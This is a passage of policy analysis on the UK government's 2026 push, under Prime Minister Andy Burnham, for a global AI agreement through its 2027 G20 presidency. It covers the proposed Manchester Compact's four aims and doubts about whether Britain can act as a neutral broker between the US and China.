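Britain has sought a position between those of Washington and Beijing. In July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, called AI the greatest security challenge of the next decade and urged countries to cooperate on it (The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns*, 2026). In September the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, presenting Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Miliband told the Security Council that Britain wanted a single set of global standards.

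The G20 has a major advantage over the G7 and the executives' coalitions because the US and China both belong to it. Its leaders have also created a lasting body before, the Financial Stability Board, after the financial crisis. Burnham referred to that crisis in the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), recalling that Britain had brought the leading economies together. But the G20 works by consensus, so either the US or China can block a text it dislikes.

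Britain is not an obviously neutral broker. The same press release announced a partnership with the US on military AI and celebrated the firing of an American torpedo from a British undersea drone. Britain was also not among the original signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish call, perhaps deliberately. A government that hopes to bring Trump to an agreement has reason not to sign a request for the kind of institution he had rejected.

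On 30 November Burnham gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and four aims, as set out in Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

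Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days before and asked them what governments should be doing. He planned to call Altman as well. The second and third aims match what the executives had been asking for since the summer, but the compact does not include a new institution. The value of the third aim will depend on who the independent experts are and whether a company could turn them away.

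Burnham also offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, which was to publish draft international standards before the G20 summit in Miami. The institute had warned him by letter that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development", although it was highly uncertain how far this would go. He read the passage aloud to a parliamentary committee, and one of its members published the exchange (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

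At the start of December the plan was still mostly intentions. Ministers had said in written answers to the UK Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that they would give full details of their priorities after the Miami summit. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, supported the effort but argued that Britain needed the support of both the US and China. G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester in November 2027, four months before OpenAI's target date for automating much of its research.
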